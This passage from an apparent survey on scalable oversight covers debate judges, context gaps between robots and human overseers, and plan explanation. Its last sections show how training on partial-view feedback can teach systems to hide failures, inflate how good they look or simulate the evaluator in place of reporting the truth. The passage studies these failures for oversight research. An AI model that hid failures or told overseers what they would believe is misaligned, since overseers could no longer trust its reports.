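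(GEDR − VGS) − Pr(verdict changes after re-encoding) = (1.00 − 0.08) − 0.02 = 0.90.

This matches the table, since the judge read every original sign but only 10% of the edited ones. The overseer could use this judge on ordinary pictures.

Asking each judge what the sign says distinguishes the first from the third, which GEDR can't do. Similarly, the direct question about the park showed that the model could see what it ignored in its verdict. The first judge needs a procedure that makes it consult the picture, while the third needs a sharper picture or better vision.

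Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four collections of questions, for a total of 36 combinations. GEDR was at least as high as VGS in 35 of them. In six combinations, VGS was below 0.20 even though GEDR was above 0.5, which is the highest score a judge could expect without looking if the two accounts were equally plausible as text. On the two larger collections, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits to details it could read in the original.

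The most striking case was Llama-3.2-Vision on 22 science questions, with a GEDR of 1.00 and a VGS of 0. But the researchers also found that the cut-off for turning a judge's scores into verdicts hid some score changes on these questions. Some edits may therefore have changed the judge's score without changing its verdict. The low VGS would be misleading whether or not this happened, but if it did, the fault would lie in the scoring and not in what the judge could see.

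These findings seem to conflict with those of Zou and colleagues, whose judges gained almost nothing from the picture, but the tasks differ. GEDR compares two accounts that match except for one visual claim, so neither is more informative. A judge can do well on such pairs and still choose a false answer when it is more detailed than the true one. An auditor should include both pairs that are equally detailed and pairs in which the false answer is more detailed.

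### When the system understands more

Withholding evidence from a judge is a convenient way to create a gap between judge and debaters, but it may be a poor model of a system that understands more than the judge. Irving and colleagues introduced the hidden picture as a stand-in for such a system. Kenton and colleagues object that future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning, creativity and knowledge as well as in access to information. A judge who lacks an article can immediately understand a sentence quoted from it, but seeing one more line of a proof does little for a judge without the training to follow it.

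Their own results support the objection, since debate clearly helped only where the judge lacked the text. Some researchers therefore define the gap differently. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assigns each party a level of capability and assumes that a less capable judge answers less accurately, even though everyone sees all the evidence. Carro and colleagues chose debaters that outscored the model judges on general benchmarks, but concede that the difference was small in some cases.

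The objection is weaker in the corridor case. The employee understands doors and echoes and lacks only a reading, so experiments with hidden pictures and texts closely resemble the employee's problem. They are less useful to someone supervising an agent that writes unfamiliar mathematics.

Debate might still help there if it can reduce a large dispute to a small one. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers that is too long for the judge to repeat. The same method works on a test log. Suppose two agents disagree about how many of 1,024 tests failed. Each states a count for each half of the tests. Because their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and they repeat the procedure there. After ten rounds, a single test remains, and the overseer checks its result.

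This works because anyone can see whether one test failed. But in a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the last disagreement may concern a single inference between concepts the judge has never encountered. The debaters can try to explain the concepts, but the judge has to rely on their explanations.

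## Finding where system and overseer do not share context

An overseer can misunderstand an explanation even when every word in it is familiar. Suppose a wooden door at the far end of the corridor is open and clearly visible on the camera feed, while the glass door just in front of the robot is closed. The robot sends the message "The door is closed." The employee sees that the wooden door is open, rejects the message and orders the robot to drive on.

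The message was true, and the employee rightly compared it with the camera feed, but checked the wrong door. This is a context gap, meaning a relevant fact that one party has, the other lacks, and at least one wrongly treats as shared. Here, the fact is that the corridor has a second door. An employee who knew that the robot might mean something off camera would still lack the echo reading, but would probably ask which door it meant.

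### Common ground

People have the same problem with one another. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) give the example of two pianists who have to play the same Mozart duet and match each other's timing and loudness. The pianists can't begin without common ground, meaning what both know and know that they share. Clark and Brennan add that partners need to update it from moment to moment.

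"Grounding" is the process of adding something to common ground, and it takes more than sending a message. According to Clark and Krych (2004), speakers work with their partners to reach a mutual belief that the partners have understood them well enough. *Grounding in Multi-modal Task-Oriented Collaboration* notes that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose, and that evidence of understanding varies in strength. A listener can show what they have understood, acknowledge the message, carry on with the next expected step, or keep paying attention.

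If the employee answers "OK", the robot can't tell which door the employee has in mind. A reply such as "You mean the wooden door at the end?" identifies the door and reveals the mistake.

Common ground can also go out of date. Bonial, Lukin and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground*, describe search exercises in which a person directed a distant robot without live video. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which could send photos on request. In one exchange, the person told it to continue down the hallway under an overhead light. The robot had moved since its last photo, so it replied that it could see no such light and offered a new picture. The person then gave a new instruction based on that picture, mentioning a red bucket instead.

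That repair was possible because no light matched the words, so the instruction visibly failed. The employee's mistake is harder to notice because "the door" does match something on the camera feed.

### Two people with different maps

The HCRC Map Task, a collection of 128 dialogues, lets researchers study such mistakes. In each dialogue, one person, the giver, describes a route marked on a map to another person, the follower, who tries to draw it on a second map. Neither can see the other's map, and the maps differ in places. For example, one giver's map shows two parked vans and the follower's shows only one. When the giver says "go to the parked van", the follower may agree and draw the route to the wrong van.

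Earlier annotations recorded landmarks by name, which put both vans under one label. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) recorded the landmark the speaker meant and the landmark the listener understood separately. They used GPT-5 to annotate 13,077 expressions and counted a misunderstanding when the two landmarks differed.

By this count, listeners misunderstood 7.07% of the expressions. Most of these cases involved a landmark that was in the same place on both maps but had different names, such as "old mill" and "mill wheel". People usually soon realised they meant the same thing. Once Li and colleagues treated such names as equivalent, the rate fell to 1.82%. In another 26.0% of cases, the listener had not yet settled on a landmark, often because someone was still asking whether it existed.

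The remaining misunderstandings were concentrated in one type of landmark:

| How the landmark differs between maps | Expressions | Misunderstood | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice on the giver's map, once on the follower's | 956 | 115 | 12.0% |
| On one map only | 2,878 | 93 | 3.2% |
| Different names | 914 | 13 | 1.4% |
| No difference | 8,333 | 18 | 0.2% |

Landmarks that appeared twice on the giver's map accounted for 7% of the expressions and nearly half of the misunderstandings. The corridor example has the same structure, since the robot has detected two doors and the employee can see only one. A landmark missing from the listener's map usually causes less trouble, because the listener can say it isn't there.

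In one dialogue, the giver's map had two places called "vast meadow", and the follower's map had only the upper one. The giver meant the lower one, but when the follower asked "a vast meadow?", the giver said yes. The follower then described the upper meadow's position, and they agreed on that one. When the giver later mentioned a vast meadow again, meaning the lower one, the follower couldn't find it.

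Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, traced repeated references to the same landmark through each dialogue. For doubled landmarks, 38.9% of these sequences reached agreement and later lost it, compared with 9.9% for identical landmarks. The participants checked and clarified when their interpretations changed, but a later mention could bring the ambiguity back. If the employee and the robot agree at ten o'clock on which door they mean, they may still need to specify it again at eleven.

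The exact rates are uncertain. A person checked 504 of GPT-5's annotations and found at least one error in 5.6% of them, which is more than the overall rate of misunderstanding. Such errors probably can't explain the 60-fold difference between doubled and identical landmarks. GPT-5 could also see both maps, which may have led it to overlook confusion between people who could not. In one dialogue, the giver mistook the finish for the start, and the resulting confusion lasted nearly half the conversation, but GPT-5 didn't mark it from the beginning.

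### Models that overestimate agreement

A company might ask a model to read the messages between robots and employees and flag misunderstandings. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) tested whether models can do this on the Map Task. Given a dialogue with one expression marked, a model had to decide whether the two people currently had the same landmark in mind. The two people did in 72.1% of cases. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, the main model in the study.

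| What the model received | Answered "same landmark" | Correct when they agreed | Correct when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 67.7% |
| Dialogue and both maps | 72.7% | 82.2% | 51.8% |
| Dialogue and giver's map | 79.1% | 87.9% | 43.6% |
| Dialogue and follower's map | 79.4% | 87.2% | 40.8% |
| Dialogue and blank images | 18.4% | 22.0% | 91.0% |

The maps improved the model's overall accuracy but made it worse at detecting a lack of agreement. With both maps, it answered "same landmark" about as often as that was true but missed almost half of the cases where the people did not agree. Written descriptions of the maps had a similar effect, so the pictures were not the cause. The researchers conclude that the model treats a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the two people agreed about it. A monitor with access to the corridor robot's map might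 likewise treat the glass door as common knowledge.

The study used only small open models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and they did not all behave alike. Qwen3-VL-4B answered "same landmark" less often when it had the maps. The results therefore identify a mistake to test for, but do not show that the strongest current models make it.

How a question is asked may matter as much as the information supplied. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemma-4-31B identify the landmark an expression referred to, first using only the giver's map and then using only the follower's. They flagged a mismatch if the two answers differed. The 200 expressions they tested included 13 mismatches that the speakers soon repaired, and this method flagged all 13 with either model. When the models had both maps at once, GPT-5 flagged 12 and Gemma flagged 5.

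There are so few cases that the difference for GPT-5 is a single expression. The score also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a program that flagged everything would do equally well. In another test, models did much better with the giver's map alone than with both maps, but the question was also easier. With one map, they only had to notice that it showed two landmarks with the same name, whereas with both they had to decide whether the people had misunderstood each other.

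The method that flagged all 13 repairs interprets the expression from each side separately and then compares the answers. The model in *Seeing Is Not Sharing* had to infer what both people meant from one person's map, which may explain why the map made it less likely to notice a mismatch. A monitor could interpret "the door" twice, first using everything the robot has detected and then using only the employee's camera feed, and compare the answers.

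Tracking common ground becomes harder with more people. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026), three "directors" each saw a different side view of the same block structure and told a "builder" how to make it. The task ended when all three directors agreed that the result matched their views, but they could be wrong.

The researchers gave language models a record of the speech, gestures and actions of nine groups and asked them to work out the block structure. They measured the overlap between the predicted set of block positions, *A*, and the actual set, *B*, as 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|). The average overlap at the end of the dialogues was 0.67 for a small Qwen model and 0.25 for GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 supplying answers that the smaller model left out.

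The models' lists of what participants jointly believed also differed greatly from those of a rule-based program, with average overlaps between 0.14 and 0.36. The models weren't necessarily wrong, since the structure derived from the program's lists overlapped the real one by only 0.37. These results suggest that an overseer can't yet rely on either method to find out what a group has agreed on. The models in the study are well behind the current leaders.

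### Training a system to raise a mismatch

Training that rewards smooth conversation could teach a system to confirm an agreement that doesn't exist. Frictive Policy Optimization, which James Pustejovsky and Nikhil Krishnaswamy proposed in 2025, instead treats a clarifying question or a challenge as potentially useful. It divides the system's choice in two: whether to intervene, and what to say. For a conversation *h* and a possible reply *y*, it defines

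*F*(*h*, *y*) = *F*⁺(*h*, *y*) − *F*⁻(*h*, *y*),

where *F*⁺ is the information that a clarification or check would gain, and *F*⁻ measures the risks of uncertainty, contradiction, confident mistakes and silently fixing an unclear intention.

Earlier versions of the method assumed that everyone could see the same scene. Zhu and colleagues extend it to people with different views by calculating *F*⁻ separately from what each party can observe. Their evidence comes from the Map Task and from questions to existing models. They did not train a model with the extended version, so it is unknown whether training would produce systems that are good at raising mismatches.

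They also found that in a different task, where two people had to agree on a dot that both could see, the number of questions asked did not predict success. Failed conversations were longer and contained more hedging. Training that rewards a system for asking more questions could therefore make it slower without helping it understand people better. The reward would have to depend on whether a question resolved the ambiguity.

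### Correcting the overseer's model

Even if the employee knows which door the robot means, the robot's decision may still seem strange. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that systems too often explain a plan only in terms of their own model. They propose that the system suggest changes to the person's model that would make its plan the best one in that model too.

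Let *M*ₛ be the system's model, including the facts, the available actions and their costs, and let *M*ₒ be the overseer's. Let π be the system's plan. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections ε, taken from the differences between *M*ₛ and *M*ₒ, such that

π is a best plan in *M*ₒ + ε.

Suppose the robot stops and calls for help, which takes 60 seconds. The employee believes that the corridor is clear and that doors in the building open automatically for robots. In the robot's model, a closed glass door is ahead and doors do not open for the robot. The employee also thinks a detour takes 90 seconds, while in the robot's model it takes 120.

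| Corrections to the employee's model | Best plan in the corrected model |
|---|---|
| None | Drive on (20 seconds) |
| A closed glass door is ahead | Drive up to the door and let it open (25 seconds) |
| Doors do not open for the robot | Drive on, since the corridor seems clear (20 seconds) |
| Both | Stop and call for help (60 seconds) |

The smallest sufficient explanation is therefore "A closed glass door is ahead, and doors here don't open for me." The robot's original message is true, but it leaves the employee expecting the door to open. The robot can omit the detour time, because calling for help is faster on either estimate.

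There may be more than one smallest explanation. If someone had also locked the door, "it is locked" could replace "doors here don't open for me". *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value such alternatives differently even when they are equivalent in theory. For example, an employee with a key would probably prefer to be told that the door is locked.

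The two corrections would make the stop look sensible even if they were false, or if the battery protection had caused the stop. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati acknowledge in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) that a system can use the same models of people to deceive them.

### When the estimate is wrong

The robot can't observe the employee's beliefs directly, so it has to estimate *M*ₒ. *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (Devin, Milliez and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that keeps a separate list of the facts each person probably believes. It updates each list by estimating what that person can perceive. If it calculates that a missing or false belief could disrupt their shared plan, it tells the person.

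This works only if the estimate is accurate. Suppose the corridor robot's software treats every object within five metres of the camera as visible to the employee. It will add the glass door to the employee's list, although clear glass doesn't show up on the feed. When the software then compares the models, the only important difference it finds is how doors open. The robot sends "Doors here don't open for me", and the employee, who sees a clear corridor, can't understand why that matters.

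If the software also assumed that the employee knew about the doors, it would find no important difference and send no explanation. The comparison would give the same result as if they really did share the relevant facts. Repeating it would not help, because the mistake is in the software's estimate of what the employee knows.

The opposite error usually costs less. If the robot wrongly estimates that the employee doesn't know about the door, it only adds an unnecessary sentence. Let *p* be the probability that the overseer lacks a fact, *m* the cost of leaving it out if they do, and *w* the cost of including it. The robot should include the fact if

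*p* × *m* > *w*.

If an omission causes a five-minute delay and the sentence takes three seconds to read, the robot should include the sentence whenever *p* exceeds 3/300, or 1%. This would not justify mentioning every fact, because most facts would make no difference to the decision and *m* would be close to zero.

The estimate should also include the overseer's vocabulary. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that explanations require shared terms, but many systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human terms. "Edge 417 is impassable" would correct the employee's model only if the employee knew which part of the corridor was edge 417.

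### Facts that only the overseer has

The overseer may also have relevant facts that the system lacks. Suppose everyone is about to leave the building for a fire drill, which the employee knows about from an email. The robot has no access to email and plans to wait for a passer-by to open the door. The employee approves the plan because they assume the robot has allowed for the drill. The robot then waits half an hour instead of one minute.

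The employee needs to know what information the robot did not use. A better account of what the robot sensed would not reveal the problem, because its readings and reasoning could all be correct.

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) use "unobservables" to mean features that may affect the outcome but are unavailable to the model. They note that decision-makers often don't understand which information a model has. In an online experiment, they gave people prompts about potentially relevant unobservables. The prompts changed how people combined the model's output with their own information, but did not necessarily improve their predictions.

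One possible reason is that a person can know about a missing fact without knowing how much to adjust for it. The fire drill is an easy case because nobody will be there to open the door. It would be harder to judge how much to change a predicted delivery time after hearing that a colleague seemed busy. A prompt might lead someone to change a good prediction because of a fact that barely matters.

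The robot could still make this gap easier to notice by listing the inputs that matter most to its plan: "I expect someone to pass within a minute, based on last week's traffic. I have no access to today's calendar." The employee could then supply the missing fact, and the robot could recalculate.

### Acting or asking

Sometimes both sides have private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a system and a person who oversees it. The system's private information is whether its proposed action is dangerous, and the person's is how much each outcome matters. The system can "play" and act at once, or "ask". If it asks, the person can "trust" it and let the action go ahead, or "oversee" and stop it. Both have the same overall goal, and asking carries a penalty.

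In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see. For this operator, the expected value of the grasp is 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. Before the robot does anything, she gives a probability of 0.30 to the second case. Her expected value is

0.70 × 430 + 0.30 × (−840) = 49.

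This is positive, so she would let the robot continue. If she treats a request for oversight as uninformative, asking won't change her mind and would only subtract 100, so the robot goes ahead and probably topples the stack.

Now suppose both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then tells the operator that the expected value is −840, and she stops the grasp. The robot doesn't know exactly what she values, but gives a probability of 0.5 that she would want to stop a hazardous grasp. Asking in the hazardous case is worthwhile if that probability exceeds 100/840, or about 0.12. Averaged over sound and damaged shelves, this policy gains

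0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

compared with never asking.

Here, *b* is the probability that the operator would want to stop a harmful action, and *q* is the probability she initially assigns to the action being harmful. In the example, an operator who ignores what a request implies will intervene only if *q* exceeds 430/1,270, or about 0.34. Avoidable harm occurs when *b* is above 0.12 but *q* is at or below 0.34. In these cases, the robot has information about the danger and the operator would want to stop the action, but she doesn't intervene because she ignores what the robot's request implies.

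The two don't need to share the sensor readings to avoid this harm. They need common ground about what a request means. If the robot also asks about safe actions, its requests become less informative. Let *r* be the share of safe actions it asks about. By Bayes' rule, the probability of harm after a request is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*).

If we extend Tong's example so that only 5% of proposed actions are harmful, a request would raise the operator's probability of harm above 0.34 only if the robot asked about fewer than roughly 10% of safe actions. An overcautious robot could therefore lead its operator to approve every request.

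Tong also considers repeated rounds in which the hazard persists. The operator may learn from accidents, since in the example a hazardous grasp topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time and a safe one never does. Or the robot can ask before the first grasp, even though she will ignore that request. If she knows that it asks only about hazards, she can use the request to update her belief for the next round. The first request has a downside and doesn't prevent the first accident, but it can prevent later ones.

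The model assumes that the robot assesses the hazard correctly and shares the operator's aims. It also assumes that both start with the same probabilities and know this. If the robot overestimated how worried the operator already was, it might wrongly expect a request to work. That would be another context gap, about the operator's beliefs rather than the shelf.

### A procedure, and what it costs

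The corridor robot, or software that monitors its messages, could look for gaps like this:

1. **Find the words and facts that matter.** In "The door is closed", these are which door the robot means and whether it is closed.
2. **Interpret them from each side.** Work out what "the door" picks out from everything the robot has detected, then from only the channels the employee receives. A gap is likely if the answers differ, or if either side has several candidates or none.
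3. **Check the source.** If a fact came from a sensor that the employee can't read, treat it as unshared until there is evidence otherwise. Being in front of the camera is not enough. An overlay of the reading could help supply that evidence.
4. **Ask a question that separates the interpretations.** "Which door do you see, and how far away is it?" can reveal the mistake. "Do you understand?" probably won't.
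5. **Ask for missing facts.** State the assumption that matters most and ask whether the employee knows anything that would change it.
6. **Repeat when necessary.** Record which door they agreed on, but check again if the robot moves, the camera view changes or the same ambiguous words return.

The employee can also start the process. Zhu and colleagues suggest questions that each party can answer from their own information, such as whether an expression could mean more than one thing, or whether anything on their own map fits what the other person said. An employee who asked "Could there be another door that I can't see?" might avoid the original mistake without any new software.

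*Grounding in Multi-modal Task-Oriented Collaboration* notes that the burden of grounding also depends on the medium. For example, an employee may be able to finish another task before answering a typed question, while a spoken one interrupts immediately.

Suppose again that twenty robots each stop six times an hour, making 120 stops. A context gap affects 5% of these stops, a question takes 15 seconds and always reveals any gap, and each missed gap wastes five minutes. Suppose also that comparing the two interpretations flags 80% of the stops with a gap and 10% of the others.

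| When the robots ask | Questions per hour | Time spent on questions | Time lost to missed gaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| At every stop | 120 | 30 minutes | 0 minutes | 30 minutes |
| When the interpretations differ | About 16 | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |

With these numbers, asking at every stop takes as much time as never asking. Asking only when the interpretations differ cuts that time to a third, even though about 70% of the questions turn out to be unnecessary. This result depends on how well the comparison works, and a wrong estimate of what the employee can see would make the comparison miss the gap in the corridor. The company should therefore also have the robots ask at a few randomly chosen stops and use the answers to correct the estimate.

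The robots should also ask more readily when a mistake would have worse consequences. A 15-second question is worth asking at a 5% chance of a gap if the gap would waste five minutes. A much smaller chance justifies asking if the employee is about to order the robot through a glass door.

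## What training on an overseer's feedback teaches a system to report

Developers can try to train a system to report accurately. An overseer marks each report as right or wrong, and training makes reports like those marked right more common. But the overseer can only check a report against what they observe, so the system may learn to report what the overseer would believe, even when it has better information.

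### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that runs a vault containing a diamond while the owner watches through a camera. The system needs a detailed internal model of what happens in the vault to run it well, and that model may cover things the camera misses. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens, the owner's screen still shows a diamond.

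The owner wants to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. People can train it to answer on cases where they are sure of the truth, but two ways of answering would be scored as correct on all of those cases. A "direct translator" reports what the system's own model of the vault contains. A "human simulator" reports what it predicts a person watching the camera feed would believe. When the photograph is in front of the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

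Suppose the company trains the delivery robot like this, and the employee marks its messages by looking at the camera feed.

| Situation | Camera | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the way | Person | "A person is ahead" | "A person is ahead" |
| Clear corridor | Open corridor | "The way is clear" | "The way is clear" |
| Closed glass door | Open corridor | "A glass door is ahead" | "The way is clear" |

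If the robot encounters no glass doors during training, both kinds of robot get the same marks, and the company can't tell which one it has. If it does encounter them, the employee sees an open corridor and marks the true message as wrong, so training favours the human simulator. This can happen even if the robot has no intention of deceiving people.

### Marks based on part of the evidence

Many companies train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two examples of a system's behaviour. Software fits a scoring rule to these choices, and training then pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well.

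In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training on human feedback teaches a system when the people giving the feedback see only part of what happened. In one of their examples, a ChatGPT user rates an answer without seeing the web pages the model read.

Write *s* for everything that happened, *o*(*s*) for what the rater sees and *V*(*s*) for the true value of the result. The rater considers each course of events *s′* that might lie behind the observation and weighs its value by its probability. The apparent value is

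*A*(*s*) = Σ Pr(*s′* | *o*(*s*)) × *V*(*s′*).

RLHF trains the system to maximise the average of *A*, although the developers want it to maximise the average of *V*. This happens even if the raters have the right values and compare the examples sensibly.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver on a computer and can then try installing a second program, either openly or quietly. The rater sees only the log file, which records success in both cases but records failure only if the agent works openly. Installing the driver earns 1 point, success with the second program adds 10, and failure subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts another point, because the rater would object to it.

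| What happened | True value | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped after the driver | 1 | Driver installed |
| The second program installed, openly or quietly | 11 | Both installed |
| The second program failed openly | −4 | Driver installed, then an error |
| The second program failed quietly | −5 | Driver installed |

Suppose the second program installs successfully half the time. When the log mentions only the driver, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure. That log therefore looks worth

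0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

A quiet attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 on average, but to the overseer it looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. An open attempt is worth 3.5 and looks worth 3.5, so training favours the quiet attempt.

More suspicious raters might remove the incentive to hide failures. If a rater assigns probability *h* to a hidden failure, a log that mentions only the driver looks worth 1 − 6*h*, while an open failure looks worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore stops earning a better rating once *h* exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

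But a suspicious rater can also penalise good behaviour. Suppose the second program installs only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. In that case, the agent should stop after installing the driver. The table gives the true and apparent values in both settings.

| Behaviour | True value, 50% success | Apparent value | True value, 10% success | Apparent value |
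|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try quietly | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

With the suspicious rater, training favours an open attempt that will probably fail, because stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure. No other level of suspicion would teach the agent to stop, because a quiet attempt always looks better than stopping. If it fails, it leaves the same log as stopping, but if it succeeds, the success is visible.

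### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name the two failures in this example and compare the behaviour that feedback favours with the behaviour that is truly best. For any course of events, the rater's overestimate is max(0, *A* − *V*) and the underestimate is max(0, *V* − *A*).

A system shows deceptive inflation when it looks better than the best behaviour would and increases the rater's average overestimate. With a 50% chance of success, the quiet attempt does this, raising the average overestimate from 0 to 0.5 × (−2 − (−5)) = 1.5 points.

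Overjustification occurs when a system reduces the rater's underestimate but actually performs worse. With a 10% chance of success, a rater who sees the agent stop underestimates the result by 5.4 points. The open attempt removes this error but lowers the true result by 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

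They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the rater's observations depend on events without any randomness and feedback favours behaviour that isn't truly best over behaviour that is. The reason is short. Averaged over what a system does,

apparent value − true value = overestimate − underestimate.

If behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is worth less, there is a larger gap between how good it looks and what it is worth. It must therefore have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate or both. A larger overestimate makes it deceptive inflation, since it also looks better, and a smaller underestimate makes it overjustification, since it is also worth less.

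In another of their examples, the log normally shows nothing when the second program installs successfully. The first program is worth 1 point, success with the second adds 5, and failure subtracts 1. The second program again has an even chance of installing successfully. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the rater then loses a point because they don't want to read it.

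If the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means success, the long log looks best, at 2.5 points. An ordinary attempt is actually worth 3 points but looks worth 0.75. If the rater thinks the chance is 90%, the agent gets the highest rating by skipping the second program. Its silent log then looks worth 5.5 points, although the agent has earned only 1.

These are tiny artificial cases, but Lang and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which deceptive behaviour emerged from training on feedback from people who had a partial view or limited time. Their model also doesn't include a system that tells the overseer how things went. If the employee relied on the robot's messages, the robot could use them to improve its marks more directly than by leaving errors out of a log.

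One possible fix is to fit the scoring rule using a model of what the rater could see and believe. The researchers tried this in four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, and found the best behaviour in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to determine the scores.

The failure occurred in the setting with 50% success and an evenly divided rater. A successful installation leaves the same log whether the agent works openly or quietly, so the rater's choices can't show how the rater values each approach separately. A scoring rule that fits every choice can still reward the quiet attempt too much. The method also needs a good account of the rater's beliefs. The researchers had one because they simulated the rater, but a company would have to estimate what its employees believe.

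### Two theorems about evaluators

Friedl and colleagues study the same problem for a system that answers questions. An evaluator gives the system a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for a system that reports what the evaluator will conclude, because the evaluator could be another AI model.

Their theorem about fallible evaluators concerns "learnable mistakes", which are cases where the system can predict from its own observations that the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. A system is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest expected reward under every set of conditions that the training covers. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest in the sense that it misreports its own best guess.

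Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to there being a glass door, and 0.95 to the employee concluding that the way is clear. Its expected reward is 0.05 for reporting the door and 0.95 for reporting a clear way, so a system that maximises reward will report a clear way.

Random mistakes don't have this effect. Suppose instead that the employee can see glass but presses the wrong one of two buttons 10% of the time. Reporting the door then earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and the other answer earns 0.18, so the robot still does best by reporting its best guess.

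The other theorem applies to an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Training may still produce an evaluation simulator if it is indifferent between systems that are equally capable. The argument runs as follows:

1. The evaluator is right about every case in training.
2. Reporting the most probable truth and reporting the evaluator's verdict therefore earn the same reward throughout training.
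3. In some other situation, the evaluator would be wrong, so the two ways of answering differ there.
4. If training may produce any system that earns the highest reward, it may produce one that follows the evaluator's verdict.

Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer correctly labels a set of simple programs to train it. The system then receives code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. It might report the faults, or say the code is correct because the engineer would have thought so. Its perfect record on the simple programs is equally good evidence for either behavior.

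Rewarding correct answers would be enough to encourage honest ones if the evaluator could always check them. For example, a football referee who knows that a perfect video review will check every decision does best by making the call they think is most likely to be right, even if they turn out to be mistaken.

### What the theorems depend on

The theorem about flawless training applies only if the evaluator would be wrong in some other case. This condition almost certainly holds for an employee who watches a corridor by camera, but it can fail in a narrow domain. For example, a sound program for checking formal proofs gives the right verdict on every proof it can process, so simulating that program is equivalent to reporting the truth.

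Both theorems also assume that feedback depends only on what the evaluator observes, but developers can arrange to observe more. If someone walks to the corridor after one stop in fifty, the marks for those stops will take the glass door into account. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgments based on full observation, which are harder to get, with many that are easier to get. This deals with a blind spot the company knows about, but a person standing beside the robot still can't see a planner fault.

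Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and the evaluator divide the world into the same variables. But the robot might have no variable for doors and represent only an impassable edge on its map, in which case it is unclear what an honest answer about a door would be. Dropping the assumption therefore makes the problem harder.

The theorem about learnable mistakes assumes that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward. In practice, an employee who reads "The way is clear" may send the robot into the glass door, and the crash would show the employee that the report was wrong. The theorem also assumes that the system earns the maximum possible reward. A real robot with a poor model of the employee might report the door and receive a bad mark. The theorem is therefore better evidence of the direction in which training pushes a system than of how far any particular system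 has moved.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Under this assumption, training may produce the evaluation simulator because it is one of the capable systems. The theorem mainly shows that perfect marks do not rule out the simulator.

In practice, training favours some solutions over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to fit simpler patterns first. It also cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes. If reporting the truth is the simpler pattern, training might favour it even when no one checks the cases the overseer can't observe.

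Training may favor a direct translator over a simulator, because a direct translator only has to report what the system has already worked out, while a simulator also has to model a person. But a language model that has learned from human writing may already have a good model of what people believe, which would reduce this advantage. Harris and colleagues add that systematic errors in feedback can form a simple pattern too, such as agreeing with the user.

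The theorem therefore doesn't give a probability that training will produce a simulator. The abstract of the paper by Friedl and colleagues goes further than the theorem, because it omits the condition of indifference and rules out certainty for any strategy that depends only on behaviour. Such a strategy could still reliably produce honest systems if the training algorithm had a known bias towards them. Developers would need evidence of that bias beyond high marks in training.

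### Describing the evaluator to the system

Harris and colleagues try to steer what the system learns by attaching a description of the evaluator to each training example. Once the system is in use, developers describe a better evaluator than any in training and hope the system answers accordingly. For example, the employee's marks might come with the words "this person sees only the camera feed", and the robot in service would receive "this person knows everything in the corridor".

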